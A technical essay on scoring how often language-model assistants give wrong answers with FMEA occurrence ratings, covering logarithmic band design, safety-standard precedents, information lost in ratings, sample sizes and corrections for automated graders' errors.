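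Another option is to follow AIAG's 2008 manual and reserve rating 1 for failures that a design has eliminated. Rating 2 would then cover all other failures with probabilities below 10⁻⁶, and ratings 3 to 10 would divide the range from 10⁻⁶ to 1 into eight bands, each with an upper limit 5.62 times its lower limit. A to E would rate 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3. This seems a good trade-off for a team that sometimes replaces free text with an ordinary program, since the worksheet would show which failures can no longer happen and which are merely rare.

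### How many ratings, and how wide

FMEA worksheets conventionally use ten levels, but other fields use fewer. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia et al., 2021) describes the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which has five levels of likelihood, with limits at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. Each limit is five times the one below, so the band ratio is close to that of the two-thirds-decade scale. Applied to the five failure modes, these levels would separate A, B and C but put D and E together in the lowest level, because the three middle bands cover only 2.1 decades. Five levels could cover six decades if the band ratio rose to 31.6, but then only an improvement of about thirtyfold or more would be certain to change the level.

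Krisper notes that people judge more comfortably on a coarse scale and tend to avoid the extreme levels of any scale. Both points matter when experts guess at ratings, but much less when a formula assigns the rating from a measured rate.

Whole decades are the easiest width to use, since a reader can get the rating from the exponent. With ten ratings, the bands would run from 10⁻⁹ to 1, and A to E would rate 10, 10, 9, 7 and 5, so A and B would again share a rating. Ratings 1 to 4 would all be for failures rarer than one in a million, which few teams could measure before launch. Nine half-decade bands, each spanning a factor of 3.16, reach down only to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so E would fall into the open band at the bottom. They would not separate A from B either, since both lie between 0.1 and 0.316.

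*Differences between semi-quantitative and quantitative approaches for probabilistic assessment of technological risks* (Rosner, Brissaud and colleagues, 2015) gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost when a scale moves in steps of a factor of ten. A French guide rates safety barriers on four confidence levels, which represent risk reductions by factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Rosner and colleagues applied the guide to a gas separator and compared the results with a calculation from component failure rates. The guide was quicker and easier to use, but some results differed by a factor of up to ten.

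One barrier in the example is a pair of relief valves, both of which must work. With the stated failure rates and a test every four years, the usual approximation gives a failure on about 2.4% of demands. The guide puts the pair at the lowest confidence level, which implies 10%, about four times as high. The gap comes partly from the width of the band and partly because the guide assigns levels based on the barrier's construction rather than a measured rate.

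When probabilities are guesses, the evidence may not support steps finer than a factor of ten. Guidance on control systems from HSE, the British safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to act correctly on 1 demand in 10, or at best on 1 in 100. Changing the first figure to 1 in 8 would add little.

### Boundary values and verbal labels

If evaluators find 10 failures in 1,000 answers, a rate of exactly 10⁻², the formula gives an 8 because each band includes its lower limit. Under Carlson's rule for the published tables, each band includes its upper limit instead.

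Sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs includes the lower limit in each safety integrity level, while Krisper's logarithmic levels include the upper limit. A team that prefers to include the upper limit can use O = 1 + ceiling(log(p/p₀) / log b), where the ceiling rounds up, and give p₀ itself a 1. This version needs no cap, because a probability of 1 comes out as 10 instead of 11.

The choice matters because small samples often produce round fractions, which can fall exactly on a limit. Including the lower limit is more cautious, since a value on the boundary then gets the higher rating. Spreadsheets store most decimals approximately, so a quotient that should be exactly 6 may come out slightly lower and round down to 5. Comparing p with a list of limits avoids this.

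Words such as "remote" and "frequent" make a scale easier to discuss, but they reintroduce the ambiguity that numerical limits remove. Krisper asks how a "very low" chance differs from a "remote" one. The words can also mislead readers about the number of failures, as "Remote" does for E on the per-thousand table. Pairing the rating with a count of failures per day, as in the last column of the table of limits, works better, provided the team updates the count when traffic changes.

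### Precedents in safety standards

The safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 are the closest precedent. Each level spans one decade in both of the standard's measures. For functions that act on demand, the level is the whole-number part of −log₁₀ of the failure probability, except at boundary values. For example, a probability of 0.003 has a −log₁₀ of about 2.5, so it belongs to level 2. Unlike a higher occurrence rating, a higher level means fewer failures.

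Some other industries use levels wider than one decade. In Lohn's comparison of approximate hourly targets, aircraft software levels are two decades apart, from 10⁻⁹ for level A to 10⁻³ for level D. Air traffic system levels are two decades apart at the strict end and one decade apart at the lenient end. Logarithmic levels are therefore well established in safety engineering, but their width is chosen for convenience.

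These levels are weaker support for rating observed failures, because a safety integrity level is a requirement that engineers set in advance and then design to meet. Lohn warns that treating the levels as only tolerable failure rates oversimplifies the standards. According to the aviation software standard DO-178C, the likelihood of a software error cannot even be quantified the way it can for random hardware failures. That claim is about whether a program contains an error, not how often a language model's answers are wrong.

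ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, is a looser precedent. It rates each hazardous event by severity (S), controllability (C) and exposure (E). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) lists the exposure classes, from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently"). In the standard's examples, which Krisper reproduces, E1 is for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, E2 for a few times a year, E3 for once a month or more, and E4 for almost every drive.

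For someone who drives twice a day, E2 begins at about 1 occasion a year, E3 at 12 and E4 at several hundred. The classes are roughly logarithmic, as Krisper says, but the ratio between them varies. The limits are also vague, and Krisper asks whether a situation that arises six times a year belongs in E2 or E3. Analysts can also measure exposure as a share of operating time instead of by frequency, and this choice can change the class.

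More importantly, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) defines exposure as being in a situation that would be hazardous if the failure happened at the same time, so exposure is not a failure rate. The pharmacy's equivalent would be how often customers ask about a dose, whatever the assistant replies. The standard then adds the three class numbers to determine how strict the safety requirements should be. Addition suits logarithmic ratings because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities themselves.

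### Comparison with older worksheets

Ratings on a new scale can't be compared directly with those in FMEAs that a company has already completed. Suppose failure mode D has a severity of 9 and a detection rating of 4. Moving from the per-thousand table to the two-thirds-decade scale raises its occurrence rating from 3 to 5 and its RPN from 108 to 180, although the product has not changed. The new scale also affects rules based on ratings, so a company that investigates every occurrence rating of 7 or more would start investigating at 0.215% instead of just above 0.5%.

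Only some old ratings convert to a single new rating. On the per-thousand table, a 4 or a 5 always becomes a 6, and an 8 stays an 8, but an old 10 could become a 9 or a 10, and an old 1 could become anything from 1 to 3.

This objection is decisive for a supplier whose customer insists on a particular table. It matters less for others, since FMEAs that used different published tables were never comparable. A team that records p can look up both the old and new ratings, and keep the old one in its own column as long as anyone needs it.

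Many comparisons also stay within one analysis. Emert and colleagues, for example, rated 44 failure modes in proton therapy without any patient-specific checks and again under three checking methods, then compared each method with the unchecked baseline. Such a comparison needs one scale throughout, but other clinics don't have to use the same scale.

### Equal steps and unequal amounts

A second objection is that people will read equal steps in rating as equal changes in the number of failures, which would be badly wrong on the two-thirds-decade scale. At 600,000 queries a day, reducing a failure's probability from the lower limit of rating 10 to the lower limit of rating 9 prevents about 101,000 failures a day, while reducing it from the lower limit of rating 3 to that of rating 2 prevents about two.

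There is good evidence that people make this mistake. Sutherland and colleagues asked 1,273 members of the British public to compare flood risks on scales where each level stood for five times as much as the last. Some saw the levels labeled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Although the researchers explained the fivefold steps to both groups, the first group averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18 and the second averaged 10.4. The second group still did better when the researchers left out questions that asked how many times larger one risk was than another, which that group could answer almost directly from the labels.

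Specialists may do better, but they also misread logarithmic scales. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs. Their own experiments included too few people with experience of risk matrices to show whether practice helps.

The results suggest that printing the rate beside the rating would help. The lower limits of ratings 2 to 6, after rounding, are 1, 5, 22, 100 and 464 failures per million queries, and they could serve as labels much like those in the experiment. An entry of "5 (100 to 464 per million)" fits in a worksheet cell. Nobody seems to have tested this on FMEA teams, and people in the experiment were slightly worse at reading the level of a single risk with the multiplying labels.

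### Fine bands and rough data

The third digit in a limit such as 4.64 × 10⁻⁴ comes from dividing six decades by nine and does not mean that p is known to that precision. The two-thirds-decade bands are fairly coarse, whereas six of the ten bands on the per-thousand table span a factor of 2.5 or less. The two-thirds-decade scale therefore implies less precision over most of the range where the per-thousand table is detailed.

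The objection is stronger when p is a guess. If an expert puts D at 3 × 10⁻⁴ but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³, which covers ratings 4 to 7. Whole-decade bands would reduce these four possible ratings to three without making the estimate more certain. The team would do better to keep the scale and enter "4 to 7" in the worksheet. If the team would treat the failure mode the same way at either end of that range, it doesn't need to narrow the range.

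## What is lost when a probability becomes a rating

An expert who enters "4 to 7" for a guessed error rate loses little information, because the guess was already vague. More is lost when a team that has counted 150 wrong answers in 10,000 enters "8". How much is lost depends on the scale and on what a reader later wants to do with the number.

### Different rates with the same rating

On the two-thirds-decade scale, error rates of 0.22% and 0.99% both rate 7, but at 600,000 queries a day, the first means 1,320 failures a day and the second 5,940. This 4.5-fold difference is close to the largest possible within a band above rating 1, which is a factor of 4.64. A reader who has only the rating can estimate the error rate as the geometric middle of the band (the square root of the product of its limits), which is 0.464% for a 7. For ratings above 1, this estimate is off by at most a factor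 of 2.15, the square root of 4.64.

On the per-thousand table, each rating from 4 to 9 spans only a factor of 2 or 2.5 in probability, but rating 10 spans a factor of 20, so the table is least precise for the most frequent failures.

Even a large drop in error rate can leave the occurrence rating unchanged if both rates fall in the top band. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions wrongly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly. The newer model didn't get more answers right (22% against 24%), but it declined to answer 52% of the questions, while o4-mini declined 1%. That difference would matter a great deal to a pharmacy, but both models rate 10 on both scales. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate from 92% to 51%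 on its AA-Omniscience test, which would also leave the rating at 10.

Saturation at the bottom of the scale is harder to notice because people rarely worry about a rating of 1. On the per-thousand table, the busy assistant's failure with p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ could rise from 200 occurrences a day to 1,000 and still be rated 1. The two-thirds-decade scale would at least raise the rating from 2 to 3.

Krisper gives the example of the European Union's energy labels for appliances, which ran from A to G until manufacturers improved their products so much that the A class no longer separated them. Regulators added A+, A++ and A+++, and later rearranged the scale. A label in watts would have needed no revision. As error rates fall, occurrence scales could similarly stop distinguishing between language models and need revision.

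### Small changes with a new rating

Suppose a failure mode's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.22 and later from 0.22 to 0.21. At 600,000 queries a day, the first change prevents 48,000 failures a day and the second prevents 6,000. On the two-thirds-decade scale, the rating stays at 10 after the first change and drops to 9 after the second, because the boundary between 9 and 10 is 0.215.

How far a rating falls depends on the size of the improvement and the starting point. To express the improvement in bands, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the band ratio. For a halving on the two-thirds-decade scale, this is 0.301/0.667, or 0.45. If starting points are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale, a halving therefore lowers the rating by one in 45% of cases and leaves it unchanged in the rest. If a team halved the rates of 20 failure modes, about nine ratings would drop. The average drop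 across the worksheet would reflect the improvement fairly well, but each individual rating would either overstate it or not show it at all.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's on three sets of difficult prompts. A 60% reduction is a factor of 2.5, or 0.6 of an occurrence band, so the starting rate is needed to tell whether the rating would change.

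OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for the GPT-5 models of 2025, shows that 22.0% of o3's responses with web browsing contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as o3's successor. For a team with 600,000 queries a day, this 78% reduction would cut the number of such responses from 132,000 to 28,800 a day. On both scales, the occurrence rating falls from 10 to 9. On the two-thirds-decade scale, a drop from 22% to 21% would change the rating by the same amount.

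Small differences in the error rate can also change the ratings. A rate of 4.6% instead of 4.8% would have made the new rating on the two-thirds-decade scale 8, and a rate of 5.1% would have left the per-thousand rating at 10. In the same chart, the rate falls by 44%, from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for its successor, gpt-5-main, but the rating doesn't change on either scale. A manager who compared only the occurrence ratings would conclude that one upgrade had reduced errors and the other had not.

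A team that reports progress in ratings will therefore tend to report no change for a while and then a sudden step. If successive releases halved an error rate from 60% to 30%, 15%, 7.5% and 3.75%, the per-thousand rating would be 10 for the first four rates and 9 for the last. The team may also learn to work on failure modes whose rates are just above a limit. Lowering a rate from 0.20 to 0.05 prevents 90,000 failures a day at the same traffic but leaves the two-thirds-decade rating at 9. A team judged on ratings would do better to lower another failure mode's rate from 0.22 to 0.21, because that crosses a limit.

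Nearly equal improvements can also earn different credit. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers three tests of long factual answers, with errors counted per claim instead of per answer:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Improvement | Per-thousand rating | Two-thirds-decade rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 4.5% | 0.7% | 6.4-fold | 9 to 7 | 8 to 7 |
| LongFact-Objects | 5.1% | 0.8% | 6.4-fold | 10 to 7 | 9 to 7 |
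| FActScore | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.7-fold | 10 to 7 | 9 to 8 |

The first two rows show the same improvement, but the second moves one step further on each scale because it started slightly higher. In the third row, the final 8 depends on rounding, since a rate of 0.99% would have been rated 7.

The limits between ratings cause trouble at low rates too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimated how often the new model would break OpenAI's content rules by having it write the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of conversation turns, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. On the per-thousand table, the rating for sexual content rises from 3 to 4, but only because 0.05% happens to be one of the table's limits, and the rating for mental health stays at 3. Neither rating changes on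 the two-thirds-decade scale. OpenAI judged that the increase in disallowed sexual content did not materially change the model's risk.

### How many bits a rating keeps

An exact probability can have any number of digits, so the total loss has no fixed size. The amount kept does, and information theory measures it in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If rating i comes up with probability qᵢ, the average information in a rating is its entropy:

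H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + … + q₁₀ log₂ q₁₀)

To compare the scales, suppose a failure mode's rate could be anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 1, with its logarithm evenly spread over those six decades. Each q is then the width of the band divided by six. On the two-thirds-decade scale, ratings 2 to 10 each have a probability of 1/9 and rating 1 never occurs, so H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The per-thousand table takes more work because its bands differ:

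| Rating | Width of each band in decades | q for each | −q log₂ q for each | Total for the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.431 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 0.699 | 0.116 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.301 | 0.050 | 0.217 | 0.866 |
| 6, 9 | 0.398 | 0.066 | 0.260 | 0.519 |
| 10 | 1.301 | 0.217 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

The last column adds up to 3.09 bits. The maximum for any ten-point scale is 3.32 bits, reached when all ten ratings are equally likely. By this measure, the old table is nearly as good as one designed for the purpose, and switching scales will save less than a tenth of a bit of information overall.

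The difference lies in where each scale keeps its information. If a reader already knows roughly how large a rate is, the rating adds this much:

| Rate known to be | Per-thousand table | Two-thirds-decade scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 0.05% | 1.57 bits | 2.07 bits |
| 0.05% to 5% | 2.57 bits | 1.68 bits |
| 5% to 100% | 0 bits | 1.00 bit |

Many measured hallucination rates lie between 1% and 30%, where both scales use only ratings 8, 9 and 10. Which scale preserves more information in this range depends on how the rates are distributed. If their logarithms are evenly spread, the per-thousand table gives the three ratings probabilities of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.53, or 1.46 bits of information. The two-thirds-decade scale gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, or 1.36 bits. The per-thousand table preserves slightly more because it has two narrow bands between 1% and 5%. If the rates themselves are evenly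 spread, so that 20% to 25% is as likely as 5% to 10%, then 86% of them are above 5% and rate 10 on the per-thousand table. Its ratings then carry only 0.69 bits, compared with 1.35 for the two-thirds-decade scale.

A team whose failure modes all lie in this range could divide it into ten equal logarithmic bands, each with a band ratio of 1.4, and keep 3.32 bits, but it could no longer distinguish between rarer failures. The number of bits also doesn't reflect how important each distinction is. Distinguishing one failure in 100,000 queries from one in a million counts as much as distinguishing 5% from 50%, although the second involves far more wrong answers.

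### Averages and sums

Error probabilities measured on different kinds of query can be combined into an overall rate by weighting each by its share of the traffic. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o on facts in three groups of languages and found hallucination rates of 22.4%, 35.7% and 44.1%, not counting questions the model declined to answer. The average is 34.1% if the groups have equal traffic, and 25.9% if the first group has 80% of the traffic and the others have 10% each. All three rates are rated 10 on both scales, so neither average can be recovered by weighting the ratings.

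Averaging ratings can give a badly wrong error rate, even without saturation. Suppose half of an assistant's queries fail with probability 0.30 and the other half with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶. On the two-thirds-decade scale, these probabilities are rated 10 and 2, which average to 6. A rating of 6 means an error probability of at most 0.215%, but the actual error rate over all queries is 15%, about 70 times that maximum.

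The reason is that averaging ratings on a logarithmic scale amounts to averaging logarithms, which gives approximately the geometric mean of the probabilities. The number of failures depends on the arithmetic mean. The two can even put models in the opposite order, as they do for three types of knowledge question in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a test of models that work with images as well as text:

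| Model | Detail | Fact | Reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, hallucination rate | 45.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.1, hallucination rate | 45.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5, two-thirds-decade rating | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.1, two-thirds-decade rating | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8.7 |

GPT-5.1 has a better average occurrence rating than GPT-5 but a slightly worse average error rate. Its error rate on facts is two points lower, which lowers its rating for facts, but its error rate on references is 3.5 points higher, which leaves its rating for references unchanged. The difference in average error rates is small enough to be chance, so the table gives no reason to prefer GPT-5, but it does show that GPT-5.1's better ratings are not a good reason to prefer GPT-5.1.

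Probabilities can be added across failure modes, although the sum overstates the share of bad answers if some answers show more than one failure. Ten failure modes with p = 10⁻³ each therefore affect at most 1% of answers. Each of them is rated 6, and the total of 60 is not useful. A reader who has the table of limits can work out that ten ratings of 6 correspond to between 0.46 and 2.15 expected failures per hundred queries, but only by first converting each rating back to a range of probabilities.

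### Krisper on lost uncertainty

In practice, a probability estimate comes with a range, and Krisper argues that converting the estimate to a rating also destroys this range. He uses "range compression" for assigning a range of values to a single class, which replaces the original range with the class's own. A narrower range gets wider, and one that extends into other classes is cut off. As a result, a reader can no longer tell a confident estimate from a vague one, which Krisper calls "neglecting uncertainty".

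Two teams can both estimate an error probability of 10⁻³ and enter a 6, even if one is much less certain than the other. Suppose one team has good data and puts the rate between 0.0009 and 0.0011, while the other has a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². Anyone who looks up the rating will find a range from 4.64 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.15 × 10⁻³. Measured by the ratio of the upper limit to the lower, that range is about four times too wide for the first team and about twenty times too narrow for the second.

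Krisper adds that once analysts have combined several ratings into a score, they can no longer tell whether it rests on firm evidence or guesses. He prefers to carry a distribution of values through the calculation, for example by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range.

His criticism is right about a single rating, but the second team could preserve much of its uncertainty by entering "5 to 8". A range can't help the first team, whose whole estimate lies well inside one band, so that team has to write down the probability.

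### Coarse ratings for coarse knowledge

People usually defend ratings by saying that the evidence is poor anyway. Krisper acknowledges that people praise risk matrices most when they have little or no data. If nobody knows a failure rate to within a factor of ten, a scale whose levels differ by a factor of 4.64 seems to discard only meaningless precision.

Converting a probability to a rating loses little precision when the probability is a rough estimate, but much more when it is a precise measurement. If rates are evenly spread within a two-thirds-decade band, a reader who takes the middle of the band as the estimate will have a typical (root-mean-square) error of the band's width divided by √12, which is 0.19 decades, or a factor of 1.56. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For an expert whose typical error is a full decade, the rating therefore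 raises the error only slightly, to √(1² + 0.19²), or 1.02 decades. For a measurement with a typical error of a factor of 1.2, or 0.08 decades, it raises the error to 0.21 decades, more than two and a half times the original.

Some developers can now estimate failure rates much more precisely than an occurrence rating can express. OpenAI tested its simulation by having GPT-5.5 answer conversations from its own past traffic again, then comparing the estimated rates of disallowed content with the actual ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of content. The test was favorable, since the traffic was already known and an automatic grader labeled the replies, but it still shows that this precision is possible for rates well below one in a thousand.

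The defense works better for *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested AI tools on questions about a collection of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. With so few responses, the true rate could easily be 20% or 40%, so an entry of "9 or 10" on the two-thirds-decade scale fairly reflects what the study established.

A rating can also reasonably stay the same when an improvement is small. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the share of ChatGPT answers with errors, with web search on, fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI advertised 30% fewer responses with errors. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-5.2*, uses a somewhat different measure and describes the model's factual accuracy as on par with or slightly better than that of its predecessors. Both error rates are rated 9 on the two-thirds-decade scale and 10 on the per-thousand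 table, which fits the safety document's description better than the advertised one.

Wide bands make it less likely that an error in an uncertain estimate will change its rating. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.2 lands in the wrong band about 12% of the time on the two-thirds-decade scale, but about 26% of the time in the narrowest bands of the per-thousand table. For an error of a factor of 2, the figures are 45% and 100%. Poor knowledge is a reason to choose wide bands for the rating, but not to discard the estimate behind it. If the expert's figure and its range stay in the worksheet, a later team with better data can see whether the figure it is revising was a guess or a measurement.

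## How much evidence a rating needs

Thirteen answers without a failure can be enough to rule out an occurrence rating of 10, but ruling out every rating above 1 takes about three million. Teams often have far fewer, and the program that grades the answers may make mistakes. For very rare failures, teams may have to rely on indirect methods or expert judgment.

### The rule of three

Suppose evaluators read n answers and find no failures. If the queries are independent draws from the stated mix, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

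(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 10,000 answers without a failure, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000.

To support a rating, the upper limit has to fall below the top of that rating's band. On the two-thirds-decade scale, this takes the following numbers of answers:

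| Rating, at most | Top of the band | Answers needed with no failures | Answers needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.215 | 13 | 21 |
| 8 | 0.0464 | 64 | 101 |
| 7 | 10⁻² | 299 | 473 |
| 6 | 2.15 × 10⁻³ | 1,390 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 4.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,450 | 10,200 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| 3 | 2.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 139,000 | 220,000 |
| 2 | 4.64 × 10⁻⁶ | 645,000 | 1.02 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |

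An assistant that receives 600,000 queries a day writes three million answers in five days. Reading them at one a minute would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

A team can sometimes reduce the work by testing only the queries where the failure can occur. If invented doses can occur only in answers to dose questions, which make up a tenth of the pharmacy's traffic, 300,000 failure-free answers to those questions put the upper limit on the failure rate at 10⁻⁵ for dose questions and 10⁻⁶ for all queries. The team has to establish separately that the failure can't occur in answers to other queries.

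In the comments on the Accendo Reliability article, a reader asked Carlson whether a test showing with 95% confidence that 99% of items pass could be treated as an occurrence of 0.01. Carlson replied that the team can use any available information, including test results. However, the 1% is an upper limit on the failure rate. The test could have produced this result with no failures in 299 items or one in 473, and in both cases the most likely failure rate is well below 1%.

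### Intervals that cross bands

If evaluators find 3 failures in 10,000 answers, the estimate of p is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to an occurrence rating of 5. The lower end of the exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of three or more failures, and the upper end is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. The interval runs from 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, which spans ratings 4 to 6.

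More failures narrow the interval. With eight failures, the upper end is about 4.6 times the lower end, roughly the width of one band, so the interval can cover at most two ratings. Producing eight failures takes about 27,000 answers on average for a failure mode with p = 3 × 10⁻⁴, and four million for one with p = 2 × 10⁻⁶. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval for an estimate of 10⁻³ based on ten failures in 10,000 answers. It runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ (the paper misprints the second exponent as −4) and fits within rating 6.

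A team can report such results in at least three ways. It can rate the point estimate, rate the upper limit, or give a probability for each rating. The table uses a one-sided 95% upper limit, and its last column assumes that every value of p was equally likely before the test.

| Failures in 10,000 answers | Rating of the point estimate | Rating of the upper limit | Probability for each rating |
|---|---|---|---|
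| 0 | 1 | 5 | 19% for 3 or lower, 44% for 4, 36% for 5, 1% for 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2% for 4, 66% for 5, 32% for 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 99% for 6 |

The point estimate works well when a test finds ten failures but badly when it finds none, because it then gives the best possible rating, however short the test was. A team using it could get a 1 for every rare failure mode by testing less.

Rating the upper limit removes that incentive, but the rating then depends on both how often a failure happens and how much the team has tested. A failure mode with no failures in 1,000 answers would rate 7. After 100,000 answers without a failure, it would rate 4, although the model had not changed. A worksheet that used this rule could rank a poorly tested failure mode above one known to be more frequent.

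Giving a probability for each rating preserves the most information, but the probabilities depend on what the team believed before the test. If the team considered every decade of error probability from 10⁻⁶ to 1 equally likely, three failures give an 8% chance of a rating of 4, 76% of a 5 and 16% of a 6. With no failures, adopting this assumption moves the most likely rating from 4 to 2, so the assumption affects the rating more than the test does.

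When testing finds failures, the simplest solution for most worksheets is to rate the point estimate and add the range, as in "5 (4 to 6)". When it finds none, the team can rate the upper bound from the rule of three, as in "at most 5".

### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the grader recognizes every failure and never flags a good answer. Teams that test many thousands of answers usually have another language model grade them, and its grading mistakes can outnumber the actual failures.

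Suppose the true p is 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good answers. On average, 10,000 answers contain 3 failures. The grader catches 2.7 of them and also flags about 100 good answers. The reported rate is therefore about 1.03%, which raises the occurrence rating from 5 to 8. A model that never failed would also be rated 8, with a reported rate of 1%. If p were ten times higher, the reported rate would only rise to 1.27%. To keep the rating at 5, the grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 5,000 good answers.

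*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education and runs 21 automatic evaluators on its product. Once real failures became rare, even a 1% false-positive rate was enough for false flags to far outnumber them and overwhelm the analysts who reviewed the flags.

Having people check only the flagged answers fixes most of this. In the example, they would read about 103 answers instead of 10,000 and find 2.7 failures on average. Dividing by the 90% catch rate gives 3, the correct number. The team still needs to measure the catch rate on a set of known failures that resemble the model's own.

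### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Another way to correct for a grader's mistakes is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. A grader's sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. If a is the share of all answers it flags, then

a = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders:

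p = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.010267 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000267 / 0.89 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the true value.

The formula is undefined if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then flags good and bad answers equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

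For rare failures, the numerator is the greater problem because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the team believed that the grader wrongly flagged 0.9% of good answers instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 1.4 × 10⁻³, almost five times too high. If it believed 1.1%, the corrected rate would be negative. Estimating the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million human-labeled good answers. If the team labeled that many answers from ordinary traffic, it would find about 300 failures and would not need the correction.

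The number of flags also varies by chance, by about 10 either way in a test of 10,000 answers, while real failures account for fewer than 3 of the flags. Even if the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, the corrected rate would be negative in nearly two out of five tests.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for the judge's errors changed raw rates of around 20% by less than a percentage point but had a larger effect on raw rates of 5% to 8%. The same correction turns a raw rate of 5% into 2.1% and makes any raw rate below 3.2% negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalog fell below zero because the specificity estimate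 was based on only three labels.

The correction also fails when the grader misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that the grader flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When *a* is zero, the formula gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. Reviewing only the flagged answers would have found no defects, so people should also read a random sample of the answers that passed.

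A team that only wants to know whether p is below a limit can adjust the limit instead of the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces a limit L on the true error rate with a limit of (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × L on the flagged rate, the share of answers the grader marks as wrong. For the top of rating 5, the flagged rate must be below 1.041%, and a flawless model would average 1%. A flawless model would need about 160,000 graded answers to have an even chance of passing at the 95% level, while 6,450 would be enough with a perfect grader.

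Other statistical methods make better use of a few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds assumed limits on how bad the grader can be, which make the estimate more stable but slightly biased. These limits help most when labels are scarce, but the estimate then depends more on whether they are right.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A failure count provides little information about p when the expected count is well below one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make rare outputs appear more often in a test and then correct the estimate of p for the increase.

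Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set an early benchmark for methods that estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

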